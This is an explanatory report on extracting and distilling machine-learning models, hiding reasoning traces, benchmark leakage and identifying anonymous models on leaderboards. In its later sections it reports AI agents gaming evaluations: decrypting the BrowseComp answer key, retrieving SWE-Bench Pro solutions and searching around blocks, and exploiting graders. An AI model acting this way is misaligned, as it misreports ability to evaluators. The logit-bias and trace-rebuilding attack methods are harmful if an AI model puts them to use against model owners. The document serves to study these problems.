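An attacker who can query only naturally occurring inputs needs many more queries. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the number is about d/p, again ignoring logarithms, which is 100,000 in the same example. In high dimensions, random inputs are almost at right angles to each other, so finding one rare example gives little help in finding the next until the attacker has about d of them. The attacker can avoid this only with a collection of natural inputs whose size grows exponentially with d.

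An attacker can avoid the search in two ways. One is to start with a few examples of the rare label, as a spammer with a handful of blocked messages can, which removes the 1/p term. The other is to query extremely large inputs. A linear classifier adds a constant b to w·x, and when x is huge the constant hardly matters, so about half of all directions give each label. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that this trick is fragile, because even a tiny amount of noise can make labels useless so far from normal inputs. A service that rejects out-of-range values would also block it.

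### What it helps to know about the inputs

In *active learning*, the algorithm chooses which items to have labelled, so that people have to label fewer by hand to train a model. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) points out that a label-only attacker has the same task, with the owner's model providing the labels instead of a person. An active-learning algorithm that can invent its own inputs is therefore already an extraction attack, and it needs the same number of queries. The attacker has one advantage over the researcher, because a model labels any input, while a person may not know how to label an artificial picture.

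With about 900 queries, which cost 9 cents at Amazon's prices, they used such algorithms to copy most of the linear classifiers they tested. When the service gave random wrong labels at a fixed rate, the cost rose to $3.65. Another defence, which altered labels depending on the query, resisted the active-learning attacks but not an ordinary learner that trained on random inputs.

In theory, an attacker who can choose which inputs to query needs far fewer labels. Learning a linear classifier with d features to error ε takes on the order of d/ε labels from random inputs, up to logarithmic factors, while active learning needs about d·log(1/ε) if the input distribution is well behaved. For 784 features and an error of 1%, these are 78,400 and 5,200 labels, ignoring constants.

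The savings may disappear if the attacker can query only natural inputs. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, give an example in two dimensions. Suppose all natural inputs are points on a circle, and the classifier's boundary is a line that cuts off one of them. With 1,000 points, an attacker restricted to those points may need 999 queries.

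An attacker who can query any point in a square around the circle needs about 44 queries. The first four label the corners, which shows which two sides the line crosses, because a line that cuts off part of a square also cuts off at least one corner. Twenty bisection steps along each of those two sides then locate the line to within a millionth of the square's width, which is enough unless the line passes extremely close to another point.

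Inventing inputs doesn't always reduce the number of queries. If a model outputs yes only when a single number falls inside a narrow interval, the attacker has to search for the interval with either natural or invented inputs. For natural inputs, *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) shows that the number of queries grows only logarithmically with 1/ε exactly when the family of classifiers has a finite *star number*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some classifier in the family has, for each input, another classifier in the family that differs from it on that input but on none of the others in the set. For invented inputs, nobody has a complete rule, and Wang and Dughmi offer only a conjecture.

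An attacker who uses artificial queries still needs to know something about natural inputs. Otherwise, as Wang and Dughmi note, the inputs that matter might all lie in regions the attacker never queried.

A supply of natural inputs also lets the attacker test a copy. Angluin's theory includes an *equivalence query*, in which the learner submits a complete guess at the rule and receives an input that the guess gets wrong. If the model has a single positive, the attacker can guess that every input is negative, and the only possible counterexample is the secret positive. More generally, a guess that labels each input as most of the remaining candidate rules do eliminates at least half of them each time, although computing that guess is usually impractical.

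Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no prediction service that offered equivalence queries, but Angluin shows how to approximate them with random inputs. If a copy is wrong on more than 1% of natural inputs, comparing it with the original on 300 random ones will reveal a disagreement with 95% probability. A copy that shows no disagreement may still be wrong on rare inputs, so this method can establish only approximate agreement.

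For image classifiers, access to data seems to matter more than the choice of queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that reported extraction successes mostly reflect the data attackers already had. In *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), attackers copied CIFAR-10 classifiers with 1,000 to 20,000 artificial queries. Choosing those queries by active learning changed the copy's accuracy by between −2.1 and +4.9 percentage points, a far smaller benefit than the exponential savings in queries possible for a line in a square.

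The review *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) finds that attacks without suitable data needed, on average, more than 100 queries for each item in the original training set. At that rate, copying a model trained on 50,000 pictures takes over 5 million queries. Most of the experiments in the review used only 10,000 to 50,000 queries.

### Models that no efficient attack can copy

The hard-to-copy models discussed so far have a rare label that is hard to find. Cryptography provides models that are hard to copy even though both labels are equally common.

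A *pseudorandom function* has a short secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish its outputs from coin flips, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but they exist if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Suppose that a classifier computes one of these functions, with outputs 0 and 1 as its labels, and that an efficient attack could produce a copy that was right on 51% of fresh inputs. The attack would then give a way to detect the function:

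1. Run the attack on an unknown source of labels.
2. Compare the copy's predictions with the true labels on about 40,000 inputs that the attack never queried.
3. If the copy is right about 50% of the time, the labels are coin flips. If it is right about 51% of the time, they come from the pseudorandom function.

By definition, no efficient algorithm can make this distinction, so no extraction attack can work efficiently on every model. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, credit this argument to Valiant (1984).

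The obstacle here is computation, not a lack of information. Suppose the key has 128 bits. A wrong key agrees with each label about half the time, so after 150 queries, the true key is almost certainly the only one that fits every label. But if the attacker has no better method than trying keys, checking all 2¹²⁸ at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

The owner of an ordinary photo classifier can't count on this protection. The owner trained the model with an efficient algorithm on labelled pictures, and an attacker with similar pictures can run the same algorithm on labels from the model. The copy should classify photos about as well as the original, though it may make different mistakes. The cryptographic argument could therefore apply more plausibly to fidelity than to task accuracy. It could also apply to hidden behaviour, such as a response that the owner has tied to a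 secret key.

### Where neural networks fall

Neural networks include both easy and hard cases. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) covers an easy case, in which the attacker sees the network's exact numerical output. Its algorithm recovers a network that gives the same output on every input.

The method works on networks with one hidden layer of any number of neurons, except for unusual combinations of weights that a tiny random change would almost certainly remove. With d inputs and m neurons, the main term in the query count is m·d. For 784 inputs and 128 neurons, that is about 100,000 queries, or roughly one per weight.

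The algorithm finds places where the output's slope changes, as the label-only attacks do with bends in the boundary. It doesn't need to know which side of a neuron's surface is the "on" side, because

ReLU(t) = ReLU(−t) + t.

If the attacker gets a neuron's sign wrong, adding a linear term corrects the output exactly. The final network therefore needs only one extra linear function, however many signs were wrong.

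The paper's "three-layer" networks have two hidden layers. For these networks, the number of queries is polynomial in the network's size, provided that the first hidden layer has no more neurons than there are inputs and that a small change in any first-layer neuron's output always affects the final output. Daniely and Granot show that most networks meet the second condition if the second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

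For their hardness result, Chen and colleagues build networks around pseudorandom functions. These functions take bits, but an attacker can query a network with any real numbers, which might reveal more. To remove this advantage, the network converts positive inputs to 1 and negative ones to 0, then computes the function. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so inputs close to zero are converted to fractions. The network therefore includes a penalty that pushes its output to zero whenever an input is too close to zero.

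Someone with access only to the pseudorandom function could compute the network's exact output for any input by converting the input to bits, querying the function and subtracting the penalty. Querying the network therefore reveals nothing more than querying the function. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, six hidden layers are enough to prevent any efficient attacker from finding a copy with an average squared error of 1/16 or less on Gaussian inputs.

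They also prove that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn when the learner sees only random examples. This doesn't contradict Daniely and Granot's result, which assumes that the attacker chooses the inputs and that the networks satisfy extra conditions.

| Hidden layers | Inputs | Outputs | Type of copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Chosen | Exact numbers | Exact | Efficient for almost all weights |
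| Two, with the conditions above | Chosen | Exact numbers | Exact | Efficient |
| Two | Random | Exact numbers | Approximate | No efficient method, under a cryptographic assumption |
| Six | Chosen | Exact numbers | Approximate | No efficient method, under a cryptographic assumption |

All four results assume the attacker sees exact numerical outputs. The efficient methods don't carry over to label-only access because they measure slopes, which labels don't show. The six-layer hardness result should carry over. Those networks almost always output 0 or 1, so an accurate copy of the labels would also be an accurate copy of the numbers, and an attacker who sees only labels can't do better than one who sees the numbers.

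The limits of chosen queries are unclear for networks with more than one hidden layer but fewer than six. Chen and colleagues say that settling the question seems closely tied to finding the simplest circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions, a long-standing open problem. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves, under another cryptographic assumption, that a small amount of random noise in the outputs makes even networks with one hidden layer hard to learn from random examples.

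Exact copies are also hard to verify. Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights. They also cite a result that a broad class of learning methods needs a number of examples exponential in depth to faithfully copy a deep network with random weights.

These theorems concern the worst case or random weights, and training produces neither. A trained network can still contain small versions of the single-positive problem. For example, Ito and colleagues found neurons that almost never switch. For the four-layer networks in the previous section, no known theorem establishes where the minimum number of queries lies between the bit-counting bound and the number the attack used.

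## Copying a language model from its text output

An image classifier returns one label per query, but a language model may return hundreds of words. It writes them one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. A service that returns only text hides the probabilities but shows every token drawn.

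With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so a 500-token answer carries at most about 8,300 bits. Real text carries far less because most words are fairly predictable. But every token is a training example, since it shows how the model continued one passage. Ten thousand 500-token answers therefore provide five million training examples in total.

### Learning from samples

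*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Someone copying a competitor's model through its public interface would typically proceed like this:

1. Collect prompts that cover the skills to be copied.
2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers.
3. Discard bad answers, for example by running any code they contain.
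4. Train an existing model to predict each saved answer, token by token.
5. Test the student, then collect more answers where it is weak.

Step 4 uses log-loss, which is the negative natural log of the probability the student gave to the token the teacher drew. Suppose the teacher answers a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. If the student says "yes" with probability q, its average penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. Training on the samples therefore moves the student towards the teacher's hidden probabilities. In general, the average penalty is a fixed amount due to the teacher's own randomness, plus a term that reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

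If a model gives a particular output 70% of the time, a service that returns probabilities shows this in a single query. With only sampled text, estimating that probability with a standard error of one percentage point requires running the same prompt 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01² = 2,100 times. Hiding the probabilities makes each prompt less informative, but someone copying the model seldom needs that precision and can usually learn more from 2,100 different prompts.

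None of this recovers the teacher's weights. The student can have a different number of layers and a different vocabulary, and it usually has considerable abilities before distillation. Distillers mostly want task accuracy, while the attacks on small ReLU networks aimed at functional equivalence.

### The final layer of production models

Language model interfaces that offered more than text output have also leaked weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars.

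That layer multiplies a short list of internal numbers by a large matrix to produce one logit per token. In ada, the list has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so every set of 50,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 matrix columns. In a smaller example with two internal numbers and four tokens, if two prompts give logits of (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1), a third might give (2, 3, 5, 1), which is twice the first plus three times the second. An attacker who collects logits for enough prompts will find that each new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent sets reveals the length of the internal list, and the sets themselves reveal the matrix, up to a change of coordinates that another layer could undo.

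This was possible because the interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The attacker added a large bias to four tokens at a time to push them into the top five, then subtracted it, using the fifth token as a reference. At four tokens per query, recovering ada's full logits takes about 12,500 queries per prompt, or about 13 million for 1,024 prompts. These queries were cheap because each needed only a short prompt and one token of output. For gpt-3.5-turbo, a larger model, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered only the length of the internal list, and estimated that recovering the whole matrix would cost under $2,000.

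OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. The paper's proposed defences included refusing requests that combine biases with log-probabilities. An attacker can still recover logits under this defence, but needs more queries. If a service always outputs the most likely token and still accepts biases, the attacker can raise one token's bias until that token appears, which shows how far its logit was below the highest one. With ten bisection steps, each logit takes ten queries instead of a quarter of one.

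If the API also stops accepting logit biases, an attacker can only draw ordinary samples. A token with a probability of one in a million then appears about once in a million draws, so measuring 50,000 logits precisely is impractical. Distillation hardly depends on such rare tokens, so text-only access protects the final layer much better than it protects the model's behaviour.

### Hiding the reasoning

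Before answering, many recent models write a long *reasoning trace* in which they try approaches and check intermediate results. Providers commonly hide the trace and show a short summary instead. The trace is valuable to someone distilling the model because it contains steps that the answer leaves out.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested this protection in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* by training a model to write the missing traces. They first collected answers and traces for 10,000 questions from an open model that shows its reasoning, the *surrogate*. They used this data to train the trace-writing model to produce a trace from a question and answer, with or without a summary. They then used it to write traces for 10,000 of the target's answers and trained a student model on the results.

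The first target was DeepSeek's R1. Its real traces are public, which allowed a direct comparison. The student models were Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench covers mathematics, physics and chemistry. The rebuilt traces in the table come from a 1.5-billion-parameter surrogate, which is much weaker than R1.

| Material used to train the student | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
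|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student left as it was) | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| Answers and traces rebuilt without summaries | 66.4% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 16.3% |
| Answers and traces rebuilt with summaries | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| Answers and real traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

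Training on answers alone made Qwen worse and barely changed Llama, so hiding the traces did hinder the obvious attack. Rebuilding the traces recovered much of the benefit, but mainly when the attacker had summaries. Without summaries, the students did about as well as before training, or worse, so the summaries seem to have leaked more than the answers did, at least with a weak surrogate and 10,000 examples. MATH500 has 500 problems, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. None of these methods helped much with programming. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, Llama fell from 13.1% to 9.8% even when trained on R1's real traces.

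The second target was GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces OpenAI hides. Collecting 10,000 answers with summaries cost $173. Zhang and colleagues highlight that Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on traces rebuilt using the weak surrogate, compared with 19.7% after training on the surrogate's own traces. But Qwen scored 28.3% before this training, so the rebuilt traces raised its score by only about 3 points.

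When Zhang and colleagues used R1 as the surrogate, Qwen scored 43.7%, the same as after training directly on R1's traces. On MATH500, training on rebuilt traces gave Qwen a higher score than training on R1's traces (76.0% against 72.2%) but gave Llama a lower one (52.4% against 59.6%). R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so this experiment provides little evidence about targets far ahead of any open model, where they expect the method to help most. Qwen's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000.

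The rebuilt trace doesn't have to match the real one. A problem may have many valid solutions, and a student can learn from any of them, so the attacker only needs a plausible route to an answer already known to be good. In later work, *TraceForge* (2026) trains its generator on traces from the student's own model family and aims for useful training material rather than a faithful reconstruction. *RECAST* (2026) works from the answer alone and treats its traces as a proxy for the hidden ones. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains one reconstruction model on several surrogates, so that it also works on model families outside its training data.

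This also weakens another defence, in which the provider alters the visible reasoning so that it still leads to the right answer but is less useful for training a student model. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can ignore that reasoning and rebuild a trace from the answer.

Training a student model on truncated reasoning can be worse than training it on none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student to carry out tasks on simulated websites. The student completed 41.5% of them after learning from full traces and 33.6% with the reasoning removed. With each block of reasoning cut to 500 characters, it completed 31.0%, and with 250 characters 26.8%, presumably because it had learned to stop reasoning partway through.

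OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a similar comparison on cybersecurity. Two copies of a student model learned from the same teacher, one from its exact traces and the other from the answers, summaries and tool use that customers see. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student trained on exact traces usually did better at first. After further training, it led only at the largest test-time compute budget OpenAI allowed, and the other student did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the result more favourably to exact traces, as an advantage that persisted at higher budgets. Either way, hidden traces seem to matter less once the copier can do substantial training of its own.

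### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the campaigns to them based on network addresses, request metadata and reports from industry partners. A second report, in September, named at least seven companies. The later figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

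| Company accused | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Also accused |

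The activity that Anthropic links to Alibaba peaked at almost three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, so a per-account cap would have to be fairly low to stop it. At the price Zhang and colleagues paid per query, 151 million exchanges would cost about $2.6 million, though Anthropic's larger models cost more to use.

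The September report also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude. If they did, those requests gave them natural inputs, and a lack of natural inputs limits many extraction attacks.

OpenAI has made similar accusations. In February, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes a July attempt to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users over two days and said people working for Moonshot were behind a core part of the activity. It did not say how many attempts succeeded. Google has also argued that distillation helps rivals catch up faster and at lower cost, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a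 Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October.

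Independent evidence that the weakness existed is much stronger than independent evidence of who exploited it. OpenAI gives its customers' software an encrypted copy of the model's hidden reasoning to send back with later requests. The attackers manipulated the models into reproducing the contents in readable form, without breaking the encryption. Outside researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI confirmed those in its own service, and the researchers could not repeat the attacks after the companies received their report.

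The exchange counts and the attributions, by contrast, come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own logs. Both companies compete with those they accuse, and Anthropic has used its findings to argue for chip export controls. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for naming Moonshot.

Three US agencies backed the general accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' records, and some of their details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and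 another model, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

### What the new defences changed

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that the company had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. This figure counts only extracted reasoning tokens, so it doesn't cover copying from ordinary answers. It also depends on Anthropic recognising each extraction.

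CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic's changes included adding a classifier that detects extraction attempts, stopping new accounts from editing Claude's earlier turns in a conversation, and charging for some blocked requests. Some developers had to update their software. Anthropic says the filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but admits that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around them.

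OpenAI reports, again from internal tests, that automated attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.2% would mean about 500 attempts per trace instead of about two, and each failed attempt would give the provider another chance to notice the account. But if a distiller with Alibaba's alleged volume lost 99% of its data, it would still have the equivalent of 1.5 million exchanges, 150 times as many as Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments.

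### How much ability a copy gains

Sceptics argue that distilled models mostly learn to sound like the teacher. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Human raters liked the results, but on tasks that the answers didn't cover well, the students closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT. The paper concludes that a better starting model would help more than further imitation.

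In a company study from July 2026, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla trained an American open model on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The student model improved at financial reasoning but did not pick up the teacher's censorship of questions sensitive in China, which suggests that it copied only the behavior that the prompts elicited. However, a student trained on its own outputs reached the same financial score, so an improvement after distillation is weak evidence that the ability came from the teacher.

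The case against calling the copies shallow is that further training can build on what they learned. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distilled examples give a model a better starting point for reinforcement learning, in which it attempts hard problems and learns from the solutions that work. A model that can already solve more of the problems has more successes to learn from, so the early gain grows. OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment is consistent with this, since further training largely made up for the missing traces.

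The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that a student model's abilities also depend on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power it can use. Results from ten thousand examples are a poor guide to what a large laboratory could do with 100 million. Anthropic claims that Zhipu distilled cyber skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, which a US government centre has since rated the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 clearly does more than imitate style, but nobody outside Zhipu can say how much of its skill came from distillation, because there is no version trained without distillation to compare it with.

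## Questions, answers and identities that leak by other routes

Anthropic and OpenAI can look for distillers in their traffic because every prompt reaches their servers in readable form. When a benchmark tests their models, its private questions reach those servers too. A provider can therefore obtain a hidden test set without querying a score oracle, so the query counts in earlier sections do not limit this leak.

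### Questions sent to the provider

To test a model that is available only online, an operator with 500 secret questions has to send all 500 to the model's provider. The operator can keep the answers and grade the replies itself. But after testing models from six companies, it has given all six the full set of questions.

A provider that looked for the test questions would probably find them, because they tend to arrive in a burst, in a fixed format, from an evaluator's account, and again when the next model comes out. The provider's staff could then write answers to them, or write similar questions to train the model on.

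Operators can ask for promises, but even a promise that the provider keeps may leave a lot open.

| Promise | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| Not to train on the questions | Staff can read them, or use results on them to choose between versions of a model |
| To delete them after a fixed period | Any use before the deadline |
| Not to log them | The model still processes each question, and the contract may make exceptions, such as for investigating abuse |
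| Not to ask for the answers | Experts or a stronger model can work them out |

An outsider can read the contract, if the parties publish it, but can't see what happens on the provider's servers. An auditor with access could check the storage settings and search for copies, but would see only what was there during the visit. Without such an audit, the main evidence is indirect, such as a model doing much better on questions its provider has received than on new ones of the same kind.

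The operator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, as the organisers of the proposed LLM Olympiad would prefer, but then the company would have to hand over its weights. Whichever side runs the test gets access to the other's secret, unless both trust a third party to run it.

Some operators share the questions deliberately. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, gives companies conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help improve those models, according to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

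### Who had the FrontierMath answers

FrontierMath is a set of advanced mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the AI company OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has the questions and answers for all but a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it was to receive only the questions.

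Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership, but not who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known that an AI company was paying for the problems they wrote.

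OpenAI agreed verbally not to train on the material, according to a statement from Epoch AI in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. As described there, the agreement covers only training, so OpenAI could have kept it and still used FrontierMath scores to choose between versions of a model. Choosing this way can raise a score through luck alone.

None of this shows that OpenAI misused its access, and nobody has measured how much the access changed its score, if at all. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately. But the technology news site The Decoder reported that he also said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

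OpenAI has the questions in the holdout set but not the answers, much like any company whose model has taken the test. The set would expose a model that had memorised solutions, but it is too small to detect subtler effects. If a model can solve 25% of the problems, its score on the 50 holdout problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Its score on the other 250 would have to be about 13 points higher for the gap to be significant at the 5% level.

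OpenAI also keeps an advantage over its competitors. Epoch AI may test any company's model, but it can't share the questions and answers with others without OpenAI's written permission.

### Answers within an agent's reach

An *agent* is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line. If a benchmark gives an agent these tools, the operator has to keep the answers away from the agent as well as from its developers.

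BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. Its 1,266 answers are public but encrypted. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6, while searching for the answer to a question, had identified the benchmark the question came from. According to The Decoder, the model then found the decryption key in public code and decrypted all the answers.

OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls this behaviour unexpected. But the answers were not secure, because anyone could get the key. Such encryption mainly keeps readable answers out of training data, much like the encrypted files in QuArch. One question answered this way adds at most 0.08 percentage points to a BrowseComp score, so an isolated case hardly matters. If a model did this routinely, the score would no longer measure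 its ability to search.

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from changes that programmers made to real software. The agent gets a project as it was before the change and has to write the new code. It is not supposed to have access to the programmers' solution, but for tasks from public projects, that solution is on the internet.

Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, report that a model in training at Poolside, a company that develops coding models, improved its SWE-Bench Pro score by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. (They don't specify whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points, so the earlier score was about 53% or 44%.) The new score would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger ones, but its scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped similarly. The agent had looked up the solutions in later versions of the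 code, which were still in the copies of the projects it received.

Somebody had reported this flaw in SWE-Bench Pro the year before, and Poolside also found it in several related benchmarks. Removing the later versions was simple, but the agent then searched for solutions online. Poolside tried blocking the main site hosting such projects, but other parts of the test needed it to install software. The agent also tried web archives and other sources, though not always successfully.

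Cutting off the internet would stop this, but some tasks need it, and looking things up is part of a programmer's job. In one task from another benchmark, the agent found a program on its author's website that solved a similar problem. Adams and colleagues don't think this was clearly cheating. They added an instruction not to copy existing solutions, which reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

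Other companies' models do this as well. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, found that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro rather than working them out. The model's score dropped sharply when Cursor removed the later versions and restricted internet access.

The 63% is an upper limit on how much of the score was undeserved, because a model that looks up a solution might also have been able to write one. If the original score were 60%, the deserved score could be anywhere from 22% to 60%. Cursor also develops its own models and used an AI agent to classify the runs, so an independent check would be useful.

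Solutions can also leak into a model's training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind, because the scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but has since examined flaws in that benchmark too.

### Faulty graders

A leaked answer is correct, but the agent didn't work it out. A faulty grader gives credit for wrong or missing work, or marks correct work as wrong. Replacing the questions with new secret ones fixes a leak, but it doesn't help if the grader accepts an empty reply.

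*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports such graders in τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, where an agent could pass tasks by doing nothing or by listing every possible answer. More than half of the benchmarks it examined had implementation flaws. Operators can catch the crudest of these by checking that a program that does nothing scores zero.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit the testing software of eight well-known agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on five of them, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving a single task.

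The researchers blame the benchmarks for not properly isolating the agent from the system that graded it. They built their agent to cheat, so the audit shows how much cheating could inflate scores, not how much it has inflated published ones. But ordinary models sometimes exploit graders too. Buntz cites a 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that some models did so in every run of certain tasks where they could see the scoring code.

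Faulty graders can also lower scores. Buntz notes that OpenAI found flawed tests in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The flawed tests rejected correct solutions while training exposure inflated scores, so the two errors partly cancelled out, and nobody could tell how large either one was from the score alone.

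### Recognising anonymous models

Chatbot Arena hides which model wrote each reply until the visitor has voted, and its public ranking excludes votes cast when visitors chose the models themselves. If people could recognise a model before voting, its developer's friends could vote for it every time.

Identifying which of 129 models wrote a reply takes only about 7 bits of information, and a reply of several hundred words contains many clues. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on 10,000 texts per model could often tell models apart, with accuracy as high as 99%.

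In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied identifying a model from its replies as an attack on the Arena. Asking a model who it is usually reveals its family, but the Arena discards votes when a reply mentions a model's name. So they collected replies to the same prompt from 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words in each reply. Even reply length alone worked better than guessing.

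In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to identify which of 25 candidate models wrote a reply. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a detector to pick out one target model, using imitations of that model as difficult training examples.

| Study | Task | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Decide whether a reply to a known English prompt came from the target | 50% | 92% to 96% |
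| Min and colleagues | Name the source among 25 models, on new prompts | 4% | 77% to 80% |
| Cho and Kim | Pick the target's reply from two, on Arena prompts | 50% | 91% to 100% |

Word counts did less well in Cho and Kim's tests, scoring 71% to 89% on Arena prompts. This is probably because Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each prompt, while Cho and Kim's detectors had to work across many different prompts. Giving their detector only the reply, without the prompt, made little difference for two of the three targets, so the clues are mostly in the writing itself.

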